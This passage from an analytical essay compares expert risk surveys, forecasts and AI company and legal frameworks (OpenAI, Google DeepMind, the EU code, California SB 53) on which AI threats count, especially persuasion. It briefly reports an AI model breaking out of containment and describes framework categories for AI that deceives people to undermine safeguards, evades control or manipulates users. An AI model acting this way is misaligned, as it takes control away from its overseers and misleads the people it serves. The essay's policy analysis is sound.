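A separate question avoided the problem of different groups. All the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them for the next five years:

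| Risk | Share of experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

Weapons, power centralization and dangerous capabilities are in the top five on both lists, which makes their high rank more believable. However, only just over a quarter of the experts picked the most popular choice.

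The two lists also measure different things. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th among the top concerns but 20th by severity. One expert who chose it excluded likely risks that safeguards would probably reduce soon, and preferred risks that were hard to prevent or reverse. Another expert chose the loss of human autonomy partly because they expected people to neglect it. Both were thinking about where more work was needed, which is closer to marginal value than to severity.

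### Where persuasion ranks

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has no separate category for persuasion. It puts deliberate propaganda under disinformation and influence, and manipulation of a particular person under fraud. Persuasion is also one of the dangerous capabilities, and AI that pursues its own goals may use manipulation to achieve them. "Loss of consensus reality" covers personalised misinformation that leaves people with no shared facts.

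The "false information" category, which ranked in the top five by severity, includes only inadvertent errors by AI. It would cover a chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline, but not one whose owner has told it to argue against a tax.

Persuasion could rank first if disinformation and loss of consensus reality were merged into one category. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts chose at least one of the two as a top concern, depending on how many chose both. The merged category would rank above weapons and cyberattacks unless more than about 78% of the experts who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation.

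But combining categories can also support the other side. An AI-designed virus fits under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and together those two categories could reach 48.4%. Separating cyberattacks from weapons would push both down the list. Saeri and colleagues took their categories from an earlier review that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, so they didn't choose them to favour any result. Even so, a risk's position partly reflects how finely that review divided the subject.

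### Eighteen risks above 10%

The study's most quoted result is that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be as low as 21.5%, the chance for the most likely risk alone. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one from their results because the catastrophes are probably correlated.

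Many of the categories overlap by design. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A company rushing to beat its competitors might release a model that helps someone start an epidemic. The same deaths could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities and weapons, and also under governance failure if regulators should have stopped the release.

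Experts differed in how they rated risks that lead to other risks. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe because it leads directly to other harms. Another gave the lack of transparency in AI systems only a low chance of causing harm, because they counted its consequences under the risks that follow from it. Both approaches are reasonable, but someone who uses the first will find more catastrophes than someone who uses the second.

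### Why forecasters gave lower numbers

Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. The 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities is about 60 to 2,000 times as high. Saeri and colleagues attribute the tournaments' lower numbers to a stricter definition of catastrophe, with a threshold of about 800 million deaths.

That could account for the whole gap. If every tenfold increase in deaths makes an event four times less likely, an event that kills 800 million people is about 56 times less likely than one that kills a million, which would turn 21.5% into 0.38%. If every tenfold increase makes it ten times less likely, the result is 0.03%, which is within the tournaments' range.

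But the calculation treats the entire 21.5% as the chance of a million deaths. If only a tenth of that probability applies to deaths, the two results fall to about 0.04% and 0.003%. The stricter definition could therefore explain the difference, but nobody can tell whether it does without a separate probability for deaths.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. When AI experts and superforecasters were asked the same question in the 2022 tournament, the experts gave a catastrophe by 2100 nearly six times the probability. Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts may be less well calibrated than forecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Their results are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the tournament published medians.

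Some of the experts' numbers are hard to believe as literal probabilities. Even with mitigations, they gave every risk an average chance of at least 5% of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This included exposure to toxic content, although one expert wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to have catastrophic results within five years. An average that can't get much below 5% doesn't help much in telling a negligible risk from a small one.

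The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 31% chance that by 2035 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The financial threshold is the same as the Delphi experts', but the period is about five years longer, the threshold for deaths is far easier to reach, and any kind of AI risk counts. One would therefore expect the panel's estimate to be many times higher than the Delphi experts' 21.5%. The most likely reasons it isn't are that the panel considered a single event, while the Delphi experts could add up losses over five years, and that the Delphi experts were more worried to begin with.

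The panel also had a different view of the most likely causes. Its forecasters most often named cyberattacks, which are also near the top of the Delphi ranking, and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Such errors fall mainly under the Delphi study's category "lack of capability or robustness", which didn't make the top five on either list. The different thresholds probably explain this, because a faulty system could easily kill 50 people but is unlikely to kill a million.

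Members of the public gave the panel's event about half the probability that the experts and superforecasters did. The public may know less about how quickly AI is improving, or may interpret "AI caused it" more narrowly.

The Delphi experts answered in late 2025, before the July 2026 incident in which, according to Axios, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Most forecasters in 2025 underestimated AI progress, so the same experts might well give higher numbers today.

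### Who is vulnerable and who should act

The experts also rated who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. They considered AI users and the wider public highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. They assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

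Not everyone agreed. One expert compared AI to a knife and argued that if manufacturers were held responsible for knife crime, they would make only blunt knives. Another preferred a comparison with social media, where users are responsible for spreading misinformation but the platforms are in the best position to stop it.

Saeri and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under many risk frameworks and would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. They cite American dam safety guidelines, among others, but a limit designed for deaths from a burst dam can't simply be applied to a probability that also covers $100 billion in lost wages. They also argue that a developer that slows down to make its AI safer pays the full cost in lost business, while most of the benefit goes to other people. This argument about incentives is stronger because it doesn't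 depend on the 10% figure.

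## How laws and AI companies decide which threats count

The experts in the Delphi study scored all 24 risks. Before releasing a model, an AI company tests for a much shorter list of dangers, and lawmakers write similar lists of risks that companies must assess. The people who choose what goes on these lists do much of the ranking, because a threat they leave out may not be tested for before release, even if it would do more harm than one they include.

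Whether a company lists a threat depends heavily on the company's criteria for inclusion. For example, OpenAI listed persuasion in 2023 and removed it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added persuasion to its own list five months later.

### OpenAI's five criteria

In 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a plan for tracking how close its models were to enabling a catastrophe. Persuasion was one of the tracked categories. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), drops persuasion and tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

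If a model reaches the "High" level in a tracked category, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it, and at the "Critical" level it must have them even during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model. No result on a persuasion test could now trigger such a warning.

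OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta:

1. **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a way for advanced AI to cause severe harm in this area.
2. **Measurable.** Tests of the ability closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model leads to severe harm.
4. **Net new.** Without advanced AI, nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with the same kind of attacker. OpenAI suggests the tools available in 2021 as the comparison.
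5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

A severity threshold can reverse a ranking by expected harm. Suppose small AI-assisted thefts are certain to cost $50 billion a year, and a huge cyberattack has a 1% chance each year of costing $300 billion. The expected yearly loss is $50 billion for the thefts and $3 billion for the cyberattack, but only the cyberattack clearly meets OpenAI's threshold. The thefts would also meet it if OpenAI added up their losses over several years, which its definition doesn't rule out because it gives no time period.

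The threshold is also lower for threats that kill than for threats that only cost money. If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, one death counts as much as $100 million. GovAI values a life at $8.75 million, which makes 2,000 deaths equal to a loss of $17.5 billion. By that measure, a purely financial threat has to be about 11 times as bad as a deadly one to get onto the list.

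A threat can also be left off the list for reasons unrelated to its size. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons partly because it can't fully study their development outside a classified setting. It moved them to a second list of "research categories", for abilities that don't yet meet the criteria but could contribute to severe harm. Persuasion is on neither list.

### Testing three threats

OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it didn't say which criteria they fail. Fraud has no category of its own. Biological weapons are a tracked category, so OpenAI must believe that they meet all five criteria. Apart from that overall verdict, every entry in this table is inferred from the evidence on each threat.

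| Criterion | Political persuasion | Fraud | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Probably | Doubtful at the required scale | Yes |
| Measurable | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Severe | Possibly | Not on one year's losses | Yes |
| Net new | Depends on the outcome chosen | Partly | Yes, if AI lets novices succeed |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not | For some victims | Yes, because deaths are permanent |

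The main reason fraud doesn't qualify is that its losses are too small. Americans reported $893 million in AI-related losses to the FBI for 2025, which would have to grow more than 200-fold to reach the $200 billion threshold. If victims reported only a tenth of what they lost, the actual total would still have to grow 22-fold. Experts expected Americans to report $70 billion in losses from cybercrime of every kind in 2031 if AI progress is rapid, and even that is well below the threshold for a single year.

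The case for calling persuasion a severe threat is stronger. Jennifer Allen roughly estimated that 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated against COVID-19 without the vaccine-sceptical content on Facebook. If 1 in 1,000 of them died as a result (an invented rate), that would be 3,000 deaths, enough to meet the threshold. But that content predates ChatGPT, so the best evidence that persuasion can cause severe harm is also evidence that it could do so without advanced AI.

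Whether AI persuasion is "net new" depends on how someone describes the outcome. If the outcome is private conversations with 20 million voters, AI makes it much cheaper. At five cents each, the conversations would cost $1 million, while paying people $20 an hour to hold them for ten minutes each would cost about $67 million. But if the outcome is 200,000 extra votes, AI adds little except secrecy, because a campaign could get those votes with ordinary advertisements for an estimated $1.4 million to $20 million.

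Researchers have measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people, which nobody could do for the release of a virus. But they often measure a shift on a rating scale, which poorly predicts whether people will sign a petition, let alone whether thousands will die. The biological tests have a similar gap. OpenAI tests what a model knows about each stage of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release, but this doesn't show how well a novice would manage the physical work.

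The fifth criterion is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet. More than half of the effect fades within a month, opponents can reply, and voters can usually remove a government at the next election. But a pandemic isn't instantaneous either. It spreads over months, and vaccines and quarantines can limit it. If a pandemic qualifies because deaths are irreversible, then persuasion that leads to 3,000 deaths also qualifies, and a persuasion campaign that brought a lasting dictatorship to power arguably would too.

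OpenAI seems to have applied the criteria more generously to AI that improves itself. It tracks this ability because a rapid acceleration in AI progress could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". The worry is reasonable, but like the case for tracking extremely persuasive AI, it rests on an argument about the future.

### The dispute over dropping persuasion

According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also addresses persuasion in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates misuse, including covert influence operations.

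The framework adds that many of the challenges need society-wide solutions. As examples, OpenAI cites its work with an industry group on content labels and its support for state laws on showing where AI content comes from. Labels can help with forged videos but probably do much less about persuasive conversations, since the chatbot in Chen, Kalla and colleagues' experiment was just as persuasive when it introduced itself as an AI.

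The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but didn't think this excused OpenAI. He pointed to the Critical level in the 2023 framework, which described a model that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. He also asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to assess the reasoning. The response described the decision as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended making persuasion at least a research category.

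Fortune (2025) reported that other critics had noticed the removal. Shyam Krishna, a research leader in AI policy, thought OpenAI appeared to be "shifting its approach". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy overall to see an update but objected that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. OpenAI still requires the tests if it has reason to expect a significant increase in ability. The exemption would matter for persuasion if OpenAI tracked it again, because further training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

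There is a good case for OpenAI's decision. Tests before release are most valuable when a mistake can't be corrected afterwards. A company that finds its chatbot giving slanted answers can fix it the same week, and most of the people it misled will still be alive. Current models are also far from the old Critical level. Even the AI that beat champion debaters persuaded only 48% of its opponents, and they only had to change an opinion, not act against their own interests.

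But that is an argument against treating persuasion as an emergency, and OpenAI went further by leaving it off the research list. OpenAI describes that list as being for abilities that could contribute to severe harm and need more study. Persuasion seems to fit, so Mowshowitz is right about this part. The replacement measures also depend on OpenAI enforcing its own rules. They are much better suited to catching an outside propagandist than to stopping a chatbot's owner from slanting its answers.

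OpenAI's research categories still cover parts of persuasion under other names. They include AI that deceives people to undermine its safeguards, and AI that carries out long attacks on its own, tricking people into helping if necessary. They don't include a model's ability to mislead voters.

### How Google lists manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards.

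A model reaches Google's level for manipulation if, in particular high-stakes situations, it can "systematically and substantially change" what people believe and do as they interact with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

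The wording can cover a harm made up of many small losses, since it refers to expected harm and doesn't require a single disaster. But it is hard to apply. DeepMind's own experiments showed that a manipulative chatbot could change people's minds about an invented investment fund, but nobody knows how to convert such a result into an estimate of harm "at severe scale".

Google seems to agree with OpenAI about how manipulation does harm. It says these scenarios have a "lower velocity" and that society can defend itself, and gives both as reasons not to require security measures that would substantially slow innovation. But Google uses speed to decide how much protection a threat needs, while OpenAI uses it to help decide whether to list the threat. Google's approach makes more sense for a ranking, because a slow harm can still be large.

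Google recommends the same protection against model theft whether the threat is manipulation, biological weapons or cyberattacks. It recommends stronger security only for AI that greatly speeds up or automates AI research.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework also introduced a lower set of levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. These lower levels cover weapons and misaligned AI but not manipulation. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google considers its risk acceptable under the framework. A chatbot that slightly misled millions of people could therefore be acceptable, although Google has other safety rules that might apply.

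### Reach in European law

European law gives more weight to threats that affect many people. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the definitions in the EU's AI Act as they stood before amendments in July 2026. It defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, much like the formulas for expected harm. The strictest rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, concern "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the models' most advanced abilities that has a "significant impact on the Union market due to their reach", or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The impact must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain".

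This definition sets no minimum number of deaths. *Recital 110*, in the explanatory introduction to the European Union's Act, adds that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its abilities, and it mentions harm to democratic processes. A chatbot with a billion users could pose a systemic risk even if it did little harm to any single user.

Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), which has a fixed list of four systemic risks:

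- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says companies must always assess these four threats. The code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision makers. It focuses especially on long conversations and on influence that people can't reasonably detect. A chatbot that quietly argues against a tax before a referendum fits this description.

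The code also gives a risk more weight if it can materialise rapidly, is hard to reverse, sets off other risks or grows with the number of users. It requires none of these, whereas OpenAI's framework requires a risk to be instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion therefore doesn't have to be either to be included in the code.

Persuasion could still fail to qualify as a systemic risk, because such a risk must be specific to the most advanced abilities. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model to be as persuasive as a leading commercial one from 2024. If many ordinary models can manipulate people as well as the best ones can, the risk isn't specific to the best ones. This is mostly not a problem for companies that follow the code, because the fixed list requires them to assess manipulation anyway.

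Fraud isn't one of the four. It could be covered when companies look for other systemic risks, because they must draw on a broader set of examples that includes economic security, public mental health and false content. But companies decide for themselves which of these risks are systemic for their model. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a letter written while the code was still a draft, in which seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act were alarmed that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

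The code as a whole is voluntary too. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the Act. The Commission could start enforcing these rules in August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Lawmakers can also act against a common harm without estimating its size. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains the July amendments, bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, and lawmakers did not have to prove that the victims' combined losses were catastrophic.

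### One incident and more than 50 people

California chose a much narrower definition. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large AI developers to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must be "arising from a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things:

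- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

An engineered epidemic easily meets this definition if a model gave expert-level help. One with 100,000 deaths would be about 2,000 times the threshold.

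Fraud usually doesn't qualify, because the act's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident. If scammers used AI to steal $800 from each of 2 million people, the total would be $1.6 billion, but it would come from 2 million separate thefts. A lawyer might argue that one automated campaign is a single incident, since the act doesn't define "incident". Even then, the thefts wouldn't count if people were running the campaign, because the act covers theft only when the AI acts without meaningful oversight. An AI system that tricked a bank out of more than $1 billion on its own would qualify, because the act includes "theft by false pretense".

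The act excludes persuasion more completely, because persuasion isn't one of the three kinds of conduct. If a company's chatbot swung an election and the new government's health policy led to 10,000 deaths, the act still wouldn't treat the manipulation as a catastrophic risk, no matter how many people the chatbot reached.

Californian lawmakers wrote the act with hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in mind. It covers dangers that could do great damage at once, and wasn't meant to rank them against other AI threats. Theft was already a crime long before AI, and the act's focus doesn't mean that lawmakers consider fraud and manipulation unimportant.

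The European code also has a lower threshold for reporting harm after it happens. If a model's involvement led directly or indirectly to even one death, the company must report it within 10 days of finding out. For serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, it has 15 days. California also requires reports of some smaller incidents, such as a loss of control that injures one person. But if a chatbot's advice contributed to a suicide, the company would generally have to report it under the European rule and not the Californian one.

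These reports could eventually improve the base rates for common harms, although they would miss cases that nobody connects to a chatbot.

### A listed threat without tiers

OpenAI has legal obligations in both California and the EU, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 explains how it meets them. The framework covers the same four risks as the European code, so manipulation is once again in one of OpenAI's documents. The Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside it.

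For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, the new framework has three tiers of ability. In the middle tier for weapons, for example, a model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Harmful manipulation has a heading but no tiers. OpenAI writes that its approach to manipulation "remains exploratory" and that monitoring models after release may address these risks better than testing them beforehand. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but has only begun to work out how to assess manipulation.

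OpenAI wrote down tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain why it has none for manipulation. The first manipulation tier could be a model that persuades as well as a campaign advertisement, the second a model that beats expert human persuaders, and the last the model OpenAI described in 2023, which can talk almost anyone into acting against their interests. Researchers have already compared models with advertisements and champion debaters. Such tiers would be crude, but they would show whether models were getting closer to a level that OpenAI once considered critical.

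The missing tiers may also be a legal problem. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, companies that follow the code must set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that none of their models has reached. However, OpenAI's public document only summarizes the framework the company prepared for the EU, and the full version may contain more.

OpenAI also describes manipulation more narrowly than the code does. It leaves out the code's references to long conversations, personalised targeting and influence that people can't detect. Its examples, which aren't meant to be complete, are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. These direct attention to outsiders who misuse a chatbot rather than to the chatbot's ordinary answers.

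That choice fits the preference for monitoring. Investigators can find the accounts behind an influence operation, as OpenAI did with the Iranian one in October 2026. But a slight slant in millions of answers leaves no suspicious accounts to find, and users who have been misled rarely complain. Monitoring also works only while the company runs the model itself, because a developer may have no way of seeing what people do with a model they have downloaded.

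CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office also discussed with companies how data on real-world use could complement tests before release. For manipulation, that data could include the missing figures on how many conversations are political and how often the answers are slanted, but none of the rules described here clearly requires companies to publish them.
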